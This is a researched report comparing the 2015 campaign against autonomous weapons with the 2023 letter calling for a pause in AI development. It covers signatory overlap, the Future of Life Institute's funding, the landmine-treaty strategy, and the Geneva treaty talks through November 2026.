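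Musk signed the weapons letter, the founders' letter and the pause letter, and newspapers put his name in the headline each time. He does not seem to have drafted any of them. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reports that Musk never expected anyone to heed the call for a pause. He mattered more as an early donor to FLI than as a signatory.

### How many people signed both letters

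FLI displayed a selection of notable signatories below the weapons letter. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots*, an article promoting Russell's film, reproduces this selection, listing 46 AI and robotics researchers and 17 other endorsers.

The 2023 names come from two lists. A PDF that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023 shows a sample of the most prominent names out of 27,565 signatures. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), on the blog Career Settler, copies about 1,340 early entries. A person counts as having signed both letters if their name is among the 63 and on at least one of these lists.

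Twelve people meet that test. The six researchers are Russell, Bengio, Bart Selman, Raja Chatila, Ernest Davis and Ramón López de Mántaras. The other six are Musk, Steve Wozniak, Tallinn, Tegmark, Aguirre and Susan Holden Martin, a lawyer who gave a different affiliation each time. Davis, López de Mántaras and Martin appear only in the blog's copy.

The overlap depends heavily on which 2015 list is used. Stop Killer Robots (2015) published a shorter list of 14 notable people, five of whom (Russell, Musk, Tallinn, Tegmark and Wozniak) also signed in 2023.

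| Selection from 2015 | Names | Also on a 2023 list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's AI and robotics researchers | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| FLI's other endorsers | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| All of FLI's selection | 63 | 12 | 19% |
| Stop Killer Robots' selection | 14 | 5 | 36% |

Hawking and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had died by 2023, but excluding them raises the overlap in FLI's selection only from 19% to 20%. Excluding people close to FLI changes it more. Six of the twelve were FLI founders (Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn), people it consulted about the pause letter (Russell, Bengio) or a major donor (Musk). Without them, the overlap is 6 out of 57, or about one in ten.

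Twelve is a minimum, because FLI eventually accepted about 31,800 signatures on the pause letter and someone missing from both lists could still have signed. The blog's copy also lists some people twice and gives at least one person somebody else's job description. The comparison covers only famous people, so the share of the weapons letter's roughly 34,000 signatories who also signed in 2023 may be much higher or lower than the share among the 63.

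Some names would appear in both campaigns even if the two had been unrelated, though it is unclear how many. An overlap of one in ten outside FLI's circle could have arisen without the weapons campaign influencing the pause letter.

### Who signed only the weapons letter

Russell recalls that the 2015 signatories included almost the entire leadership of the AI field. The pause letter didn't have that. Seven people in FLI's 2015 selection had already been president of the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, and none of them is on a 2023 list. (Selman, who is, became its president later.)

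Some of the clearest losses were among signatories from the big technology companies. The 2015 selection includes Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman, Peter Norvig and Geoffrey Hinton, all at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Yann LeCun of Facebook. None of the six is on a 2023 list, apart from the forged LeCun signature that FLI removed. Information Age's *Experts demand time out in AI race* found only one Meta employee, three from Google and three from DeepMind among the early signatories. One of the three from DeepMind was Krakovna, a founder of FLI.

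The obvious explanation is that the weapons letter required nothing of these people's employers, while the pause letter asked some of the same companies to stop building their next product. Several of the people also said they disagreed with the proposed pause on its merits.

Hassabis said he did not sign the letter because a six-month moratorium would not help. He argued that the whole world, including China, would need to pause, but the moratorium would stop only those who agreed to it, and nobody would monitor it. He added that a long pause could make things worse because chips would keep improving, so after a ten-year moratorium, for example, a lone programmer might have as much computing power at home as a data centre has today.

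The argument about chips hardly applies to a six-month pause. The arguments about China and monitoring are more serious, but they also apply to a ban on autonomous weapons, which Hassabis had supported. He could reply that a weapons treaty would at least bind the states that joined it, whereas FLI was asking for a voluntary halt first. That reply is partly persuasive, although FLI did want the pause to be verifiable and wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't.

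Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also signed the 2017 founders' letter. By 2023 he was running another AI company, Inflection. He doesn't seem to have given a reason for not signing the pause letter, but his views on timing would explain it. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the interviewer recalls him saying that a slowdown might well become necessary as AI approached dangerous capabilities, though perhaps not for another ten years. Like Altman, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, according to *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*.

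Toby Walsh's absence is more surprising. He had announced the weapons letter with Russell and organised the founders' letter, and he had no large model to protect. His name is on neither 2023 list, and it is unclear why. Information Age doesn't mention him among the Australian signatories either, although it names only some of them.

Two people in the 2015 selection represented organisations that specialised in weapons: Stephen Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, and Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Neither is on a 2023 list. Two people are too few to conclude much from, and at least one specialist did sign in 2023, Paddy Walker, who had written a doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons. Still, most of the people who campaigned on both issues came from AI research and FLI, and very few came from the disarmament organisations.

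### Who paid for the work

Musk and Tallinn gave money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and signed both letters. According to FLI's *Finances*, Musk provided the seed funding for its AI safety grant programme shortly after 2014, which FLI calls the first academic programme of its kind. Tallinn has donated in the past and has been on the board since the beginning.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more than either. FLI calls him its largest donor "by far" and says that his unconditional 2021 gift partly serves as an endowment. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. FLI has funded itself from its reserves since then. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* put its 2024 spending at about $17 million and its income from individual and new donors at $85,000. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million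 in grants to charitable organisations and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

Critics of the pause letter concentrated on Musk. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 in 2021 (about $4.2 million) and was its largest listed donor. The amount probably comes from FLI's entry in the EU's register of lobbyists, which covers its funding. Reuters at first called the foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" donor. The correction matters because, on InfluenceWatch's valuation, Buterin's gift in the same year was worth about 160 times as much as the Musk Foundation's. Large holdings of cryptocurrency can be hard to sell at their quoted price, but even a tenth of that value would be about 16 times the Musk Foundation's gift.

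Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper cited in the pause letter, told Reuters that FLI was promoting priorities and a narrative about AI that benefited its own supporters. She and her co-authors also connected FLI with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They objected to letting "a few privileged individuals" set the priorities for everyone else.

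Mitchell's charge could mean that donors stood to gain commercially, or that FLI spread ideas its donors already held. The first reading is somewhat plausible for Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left on poor terms in 2018 and later had his own AI company. A pause would have helped any competitor catch up with OpenAI, but it would have helped Musk much less once he reached the level of GPT-4, because the limit applied to every laboratory. The second reading is more plausible, because Musk and Tallinn had both worried about advanced AI for years. It is also less damaging, since donors normally give to organisations they agree with.

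FLI denies that its donors direct it. It accepts no money from large technology companies or from those trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task, and it now names Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, Buterin has said that his gift doesn't imply any involvement in FLI's policy decisions. On its older finance page, FLI stated that no donor except Tallinn influenced its positions. On the current page, it adds that he is one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy. These are all statements by interested parties, but nobody seems to have produced evidence that a donor shaped the text of either letter.

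Buterin's gift came after the weapons letter, *Slaughterbots* and the 2018 pledge, so it did not pay for FLI's best-known weapons projects, which ran on a much smaller budget. By the time of the pause letter, FLI could afford a permanent policy staff and no longer depended on Musk.

### Which worry came first

Several of the people involved in the weapons campaign may have feared advanced AI all along. If so, the campaign was more of a detour than a preparation for the pause letter, even though it came first, and FLI's real concern in 2023 was the one it had started with.

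This is mostly right for FLI as an organisation. Musk's seed money went to research on AI safety, and FLI's January 2015 letter on research priorities came out six months before the weapons letter. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* noted at the time that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all recently warned about the dangers of AI in general, although Wozniak had decided that people would be fine as the robots' pets. Tallinn had also helped found CSER, which studies threats to humanity as a whole.

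FLI linked its weapons work to its larger concern. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, called governing these weapons an "early test" of whether countries could cooperate on AI. Jones argued that if countries let machines decide to kill people, it would be hard to insist on human responsibility in subtler cases, such as AI in courts and hospitals. And if countries could not avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it was "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless race to AGI.

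The weapons campaign may not have begun as preparation for work on AGI. Jones was writing five years after the weapons letter and may have been fitting a strategy to work that FLI was already doing. He also described autonomous weapons as a catastrophic risk in themselves, so FLI had a reason to oppose them whatever happened with AGI. States had still not agreed on a treaty, the "early test", when FLI called for a pause in March 2023, and by Jones's reasoning this made a race to AGI harder to prevent.

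The view that the weapons campaign was a detour from work on larger AI risks fits some of the people involved badly. Russell entered the weapons debate because Human Rights Watch asked him to, and he already had a background in nuclear arms control. Bengio opposed autonomous weapons for years before he thought a pause was necessary. Suleyman signed the weapons letter when he was apparently sceptical of the larger risks from AI.

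For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious, and the roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to get regulators' attention. The sample is small, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk. But FLI evidently did not need its signatories to share its founders' fears, just as it had not in 2015.

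## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the landmine-treaty model

Disarmament charities were campaigning against autonomous weapons before FLI existed. They took their strategy, which they call humanitarian disarmament, from the earlier campaign against landmines. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes it as an attempt to reduce the suffering that weapons cause by creating norms, with charities, survivors and sympathetic governments working together. The strategy has led to several treaties, but it suited autonomous weapons less well than landmines, and FLI used very little of it in the pause letter.

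### How campaigners won a ban on landmines

In the early 1990s most governments still regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons, and the CCW placed only weak limits on them. Organisations that had seen the injuries in field hospitals wanted a ban. Several of them, including Human Rights Watch, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand groups eventually joined. They had a treaty five years later:

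1. The coalition made one demand, a complete ban. When governments reviewed the CCW's rules in 1995 and 1996, they preferred to distinguish "smart" mines from "dumb" ones, and the campaigners refused to settle for that.
2. Campaigners made the victims visible. They published hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and survivors told diplomats what had happened to them.
3. They attached a stigma to the weapon. They likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, because both kill indiscriminately, and published lists of the governments that opposed a ban. They also cited studies suggesting that mines had little effect on who won a war.
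4. A few states took the lead. Belgium adopted a national ban, and in 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside the UN.
5. Those states chose rules that nobody could use to block them. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority was enough. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text.

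States signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

Campaigners argue that a ban is worthwhile even without the largest armies, because stigma also affects governments that never sign. Landmines are their best evidence, since production and trade almost stopped worldwide. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic counts 94 member states that have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 that have finished clearing their land. A partial ban was also worth having because a country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer, whatever China does.

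### What the other treaties added

States had already banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had fielded them. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats this as proof that governments can prohibit an emerging weapon in time. The campaign against these lasers was much quieter than the one against landmines. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how the lasers damage people's eyes and affect their lives afterwards, and it relied on persuading governments rather than shaming them. The United States came to support a ban it had opposed, so the states in the CCW could agree by consensus.

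The laser ban, however, covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently, which the governments that agreed to it had decided they didn't need. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and disable sensors, and the ban didn't affect surgical lasers.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, was a second success for the Ottawa method. After talks in the CCW failed in 2006, Norway invited willing states to negotiate outside it. Only 25 states had supported a declaration on cluster munitions, and the organisers worried that too few would come. The treaty also required states to help survivors, and these duties have since influenced how governments interpret other disarmament treaties.

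In 2017, states without nuclear weapons went through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and adopted a treaty banning them. This extended the landmine-treaty model to weapons that some governments consider essential to their survival. No nuclear-armed state has joined. If stigma does work against nuclear weapons, it will take much longer than it did with landmines.

Even the landmine treaty is now losing members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine suspended the landmine treaty in July 2025, which the Harvard clinic considers unlawful. All six cited national security and border Russia, which never joined, and governments had found it fairly easy to give up mines when they did not expect an invasion.

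The clinic interviewed 14 campaigners about these setbacks and advises campaigners to add appeals to national interest, such as the argument that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. Stuart Russell made a similar argument to diplomats in 2015, after concluding that a purely humanitarian case was a mistake. The argument has a weakness in Finland and Poland, where the likely enemy has not joined the ban.

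### Using the same strategy on killer robots

Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2020) dates the coalition's founding to October 2012, six months before its public launch in London. The founders were Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group mostly of academics) and five other organisations. Human Rights Watch published a long report on killer robots in November 2012. A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, described the report as a sign that Human Rights Watch meant to lead a coalition that included its old partners from the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns. This largely happened. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became the coordinator, and Mines Action Canada, another founder, is now the coalition's legal and financial sponsor.

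The coalition openly copied earlier campaigns. "We've been there before," Wareham wrote in the kit, explaining that after the CCW failed on landmines and cluster munitions, willing states made treaties without it. She thought the same could happen with autonomous weapons, even if some major military powers refused to sign.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, offer a less flattering explanation for the resemblance. They studied six disarmament campaigns and found that the same organisations, and often the same individuals, ran one after another. Building a coalition takes far more resources than keeping one going, and campaigners who have spent years learning arms-control law and UN procedure look for another issue where they can use what they know. On this account, the timing of a campaign depends less on whether governments are ready than on whether campaigners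 have time and want to reach the issue before their competitors do.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the choice of killer robots hard to explain on any theory but their own, because there was no identifiable group of victims, the message was complicated, and no government had offered to lead. Their explanation probably accounts for some of what happened. But the campaigners also had a principled reason to start early. They wanted to prevent the weapons from coming into use, which meant acting before there were victims.

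The coalition grew from 54 organisations in 2015 to 253 in 70 countries by March 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) shows what a standing coalition does in a year. The campaign contacted representatives of 171 states before a UN vote, gave member groups $224,900 in small grants, and persuaded 57 parliamentarians in seven countries to sign a pledge. It also helped with a conference of Caribbean governments, which endorsed a treaty.

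Open letters were one of the campaign's many tools. The *Campaigner's Kit* has a chapter called "How to Do a Scientist Letter". In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Scientific American, 2015), campaigners wrote that they "very much welcome" FLI's weapons letter. Wareham's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2017) drew diplomats' attention to the company founders' letter about a week after its release. FLI was not formally a member of the coalition, but the two divided the work well. FLI could enlist famous scientists, and the coalition had people in Geneva and national capitals who would keep mentioning them. The pause letter had no such partner to keep raising it with ministries after the news coverage ended.

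### Where the strategy fitted badly

The campaign at first argued mainly that autonomous weapons would be indiscriminate, as landmines are. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warned, much as Russell did, that this argument fails once the software can tell civilians from soldiers. The case against landmines did not have this weakness, because landmines cannot learn to make that distinction.

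Rosert and Sauer went on to compare the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. They pointed to several differences:

- The campaigners had no photographs of victims and no data on casualties. Autonomous weapons would not even cause a characteristic injury, as mines and blinding lasers do.
- A landmine is a type of object. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one with a human pilot.
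- The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the weapons sound like science fiction, so opponents could say that the talks were premature.
- No influential state had taken the role that Canada played for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, with Austria the only EU member among them.

The military value of autonomous weapons made the campaign's work harder. A weapon that needs no radio link is difficult to jam and can react faster than a human operator. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Potential and Peril*, in Communications of the ACM, that such weapons might also follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Campaigners against landmines could answer generals' objections with studies showing that mines achieved little, but nobody could produce a comparable study of weapons that armies were only starting to build.

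Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, an argument that holds however accurate the machine is. They also wanted the campaign to seek a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They thought the campaign had too few supporters to leave the CCW, so it should stay and press for majority voting, which the convention does not rule out.

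The campaign had already begun moving in this direction. In November 2019 it published elements for a treaty, which Human Rights Watch defended a year later. The elements include a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They also prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Human Rights Watch justified the second prohibition mainly by appealing to dignity.

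The campaign did not accept that the old treaties were poor models, and its best argument was about how to define the banned weapons. The landmine treaty bans mines that a victim sets off but allows very similar devices that a soldier detonates by remote control. States had therefore already used human control to distinguish between weapons that might look alike. The argument is good in principle but less convincing on enforcement, because an inspector can see how a mine is triggered more easily than what a drone's software will do.

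The campaign rejected the advice about staying in the CCW and turned increasingly to the UN General Assembly. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* describes the delay in doing so as surprising. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each left Geneva after one failure, while the killer robots campaign stayed for about ten years. By March 2024 the campaign counted 117 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, a looser commitment than supporting a ban.

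### What the pause letter used

| Element | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing coalition | Over 1,000 organisations | 253 organisations by 2024 | None; FLI and a list of signatories |
| One demand | A complete ban | A ban at first, later a treaty with prohibitions and duties | A six-month pause, plus a long list of policies |
| Testimony from victims | Central | Very little | None |
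| Stigma | On the weapon and on states that kept it | On machines that decide to kill | Hardly any |
| Core group of states | Canada, Belgium and others | No leading state for years | None |
| Draft treaty | Yes | Elements of one, from 2019 | None |
| Major powers | Not needed | Not needed, according to the campaign | Needed from the start |

The single demand is the closest match. "Pause" is as easy to grasp as "ban landmines", and it made better headlines than anything else in the letter. But a ban is permanent, and the coalition never wanted anything less. In the weapons debate, Christof Heyns had proposed a moratorium in 2013, and so did Arkin, who opposed a total ban and wanted a halt "until there is more understanding". FLI didn't cite either of them, but it asked for a halt that would end once developers met a safety standard, which was closer to their proposals than to the coalition's.

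FLI also avoided shaming laboratories, probably on purpose, because it thought they wanted to slow down. The landmine campaigners, by contrast, readily shamed governments that kept mines.

The last row shows the most important difference. Axworthy's process worked because it did not wait for reluctant states. FLI wanted a pause that included "all key actors", so a single large laboratory could defeat it by continuing its work. In that respect the pause letter was closer to the CCW, with its consensus rule, than to the Ottawa process. As an alternative, FLI proposed that governments impose a moratorium, but it had not prepared any of them to do so. The coalition has always asked for law. In February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that a summit on military AI would produce only "unenforceable guidelines".

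### How the disarmament groups responded

Stop Killer Robots does not seem to have taken a public position on the pause letter. Its chronology records many other people's statements about autonomous weapons but has no entry for the letter, and its annual report for the following year does not appear to discuss it. The coalition was aware of generative AI, since the report mentions campaign material made with ChatGPT.

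Stop Killer Robots already had its own way of talking about AI in general. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, it brought 68 campaigners from 29 countries to Costa Rica for a conference on "digital dehumanisation", by which it means reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions about them. Autonomous weapons are the extreme case, but the idea also covers facial recognition, policing and border control. It does not depend on how capable a system is, so it clearly applies to a crude program that picks targets by body heat but not to a very capable one that proves theorems.

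Some members of the coalition did discuss the AI race that spring, but their concerns differed from FLI's. In Human Rights Watch's *Pandora's Box* (2023), an interview published five weeks after the pause letter, Anna Bacciarelli talked about privacy, bias, misinformation and the Kenyan workers who sifted through toxic material for OpenAI's contractor, some for less than $2 an hour. She wanted companies and regulators to "pause and consider some of the big questions" before release, but didn't mention FLI's proposal. She doubted that companies could regulate themselves and called for binding law. That October, Human Rights Watch joined 86 other groups in urging Congress to address AI's risks to society, particularly to marginalised communities, according to its *US* (2023).

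Amnesty International was more openly critical, but of a different text, the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its British branch sat on the steering committee of the UK campaign against killer robots, and Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the government on the campaign's behalf. In Amnesty International's *Global* (2023), two of its American staff saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the executives who signed it were building the technology and had the power to make it safe. The two staff members asked for human rights checks during development but did not call for a halt.

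The American consumer group Public Citizen held both positions. It called for a pause on generative AI until the government had meaningful safeguards in place, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Urged to Just Say No to AI-Powered Killer Robots* reports that it also led a letter against autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the group belonged to the coalition. Its reasons for a pause included the loss of media jobs and the energy that large models use, which are again harms to people now.

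So "ignored" describes the coalition's response better than "opposed". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's theory would predict this, because limiting training runs requires knowledge of chips and cloud computing, and little of what a landmine campaigner knows would help. The coalition may also have been busy with other work, since it had just won the Latin American and Caribbean call for a treaty.

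### Pause campaigning after March 2023

New groups soon took up the demand for a pause. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and its volunteers held street protests, which FLI had not asked its signatories to do. ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, mainly lobbies politicians. In September 2025 a group of researchers, Nobel laureates and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for.

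All three are more like the landmine campaign than the pause letter was, because they address governments and want binding rules. But none of them seems to have said that it took its strategy from the landmine campaign or Stop Killer Robots, and most campaigns lobby politicians. The red lines deadline matches the one that the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross set in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, though that may well be a coincidence.

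The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself began working with partners. In October 2023 it published a letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asking for three US policies to deal with both "present harms and emerging threats". The letter looks like a response to critics who had accused FLI of neglecting existing harms, though FLI may have had other reasons for it. In February 2024 FLI published a letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, for which it lists 2,672 signatories.

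More organisations have endorsed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration than belong to Stop Killer Robots. Endorsing a text takes much less work than belonging to a coalition that shares grants, lobbies jointly and holds regional conferences. But the endorsements give FLI a list of groups that might do that work, which it lacked in 2023.

### Applying the strategy to AI development

Supporters of a pause could learn from the landmine campaign that they don't need approval from the United States or China to begin. A group of smaller states could write a treaty, invite others to join and stigmatize reckless AI development. Some advocates of a pause argued in 2023 that stigma would matter more than regulation, because companies depend on staff, investors and public goodwill. Governments sometimes act before there are victims, as they did when they banned blinding lasers.

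Smaller states might even have more influence here than they had over mines. Canada could not stop Russia from making mines, which are cheap and simple. But some of the equipment essential for making advanced chips comes from the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries belonged to the core group, they could refuse to supply anyone who broke the rules. This seems to be the best argument for trying the strategy, although both countries rely on the United States for defence and would be reluctant to use that power against American companies.

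The first argument against applying the landmine-treaty model to AI is that a partial ban would achieve little. If 100 countries without large AI laboratories promised not to build any, very little would change, and those countries would not gain the local safety that a landmine ban can bring. People who fear that an advanced system could escape human control think it would endanger everyone wherever it was built. By their own reasoning, a treaty that leaves out the leading developers fails at its main purpose and could only be a first step towards including them.

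Those developers and their governments would also have far more to lose from a pause than armies did from giving up mines. The recent withdrawals suggest that a government will leave a ban when it decides that it needs the weapon after all. AI is useful to armies, but also to hospitals, banks and nearly everyone else. Human Rights Watch answers this problem by pointing out that treaties on chemicals and lasers ban only the weapons, which protects peaceful uses. A general pause on training cannot do this, because it applies whatever the model is for.

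Victims are the element that has changed most since the campaign against killer robots began. Bacciarelli mentioned a Belgian woman who says her husband killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and families like hers could give the kind of testimony that moved diplomats in the 1990s. But the chatbot was already on the market, and FLI's pause would have left it there. Such testimony supports rules on how companies design chatbots and whom they offer them to. A campaigner who wanted to use it to argue for a halt on larger models would have to explain why the next model is the problem.

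## The Geneva weapons talks and the calls for an international AI agency

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028. When FLI wrote the pause letter, it knew these talks well and had seen a few governments delay a treaty that most others wanted, but it left diplomacy out of the letter. The proposals for an international AI agency in spring 2023 came mostly from other people, who often had nuclear inspections in mind.

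### The talks from 2014 to 2023

Diplomats could not decide anything at the early meetings, including the one that Stuart Russell addressed. A formal expert group first met in November 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill, then India's ambassador for disarmament. In 2018 he got its members to agree on ten guiding principles, and states added an eleventh a year later. Under the principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for using them. Russia and the United States could accept the principles because they did not require any army to give anything up.

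Supporters of new law wanted a protocol. The CCW itself is only a framework, and the actual rules are in five protocols, each about one sort of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government that dislikes a new one can stay out. But the consensus rule also lets that government stop everyone else from writing it. The newest of the five dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, points out. (Magnus Løvold follows the talks for Lex International, an advocacy group.)

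Every five years or so, the member states hold a review conference, where they can give the expert group a new task. Supporters of a treaty hoped the December 2021 conference would give permission to start negotiating, but it approved only ten more days of discussion in 2022.

Costa Rica then tried a different forum, hosting 33 Latin American and Caribbean states on 23 and 24 February 2023. They called for a binding treaty in the Belén Communiqué. Max Tegmark attended and made a statement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023), the hope was to build support for a treaty while "gradually sidelining" Geneva. A week earlier, Russell had joined two of the institute's employees on a panel about military AI in The Hague.

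The same newsletter, published three weeks before the date on the pause letter, contains an early version of the letter's complaint. FLI wrote that AI laboratories had teamed up with big technology companies, that the media were calling the result an "AI Arms Race", and that ethics and safety standards would probably suffer. It reminded readers that, under the Asilomar principles, developers should avoid such races.

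FLI was therefore working on both subjects in the same weeks and was worried about an arms race in each. But it didn't connect them in the newsletter, and in the pause letter it didn't follow Belén's plan of starting with whoever was willing.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, although its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In November 2023, its disarmament committee backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against, and the United States voted in favour.

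On 29 October 2026 the committee voted on another resolution, with an almost identical result of 163 to 5 and nine abstentions. But Løvold lists the United States and Israel among the five opponents, along with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The later resolution was stronger because it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Keeping 163 votes was therefore something of an achievement, but losing the American vote probably mattered more.

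In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Diplomats use "instrument" to mean an agreed text that may or may not be binding. The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, and more than 70 states declared that month that they were willing to start negotiating a binding treaty.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pushed for a decision to start treaty negotiations. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum it sponsored in New York on 23 September with the UN Human Rights Office, the Red Cross, The Elders and the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Austria's foreign minister said the time for discussion was over. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would also assure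 states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests", an assurance military powers had been asking for all along. Anna Hehir, FLI's head of military AI, argued that states already had a draft text and only needed to start negotiating.

Hehir was right that a text existed, but Løvold considers it heavily watered down. States had agreed on it by consensus, so it contained only what both Russia and the United States would accept.

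### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 member states had two proposed timetables to consider when they met in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Before the meeting, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol.

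Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks. According to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), it also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), they made up about three-quarters of its members, more than the two-thirds majority that was enough for the landmine treaty.

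What happened to the text is clearest in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
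| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, and the expert group is to report back in 2028.

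Accounts of who was to blame differ. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true. The United States wanted a weak text and got one, but it did not get the five years it wanted.

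More than two countries opposed binding rules. Stanciuc writes that EU diplomats named the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting them, and that France wanted a partly binding "hybrid document". China, though, was apparently willing to accept a new protocol. This slightly weakens the case of critics of an AI pause, who often name China as the country that would never agree to limits, although a government gives up little by supporting a treaty that it knows Russia will block.

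*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the outcome as a "significant step forward". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty. Tegmark called the outcome an "empty agreement".

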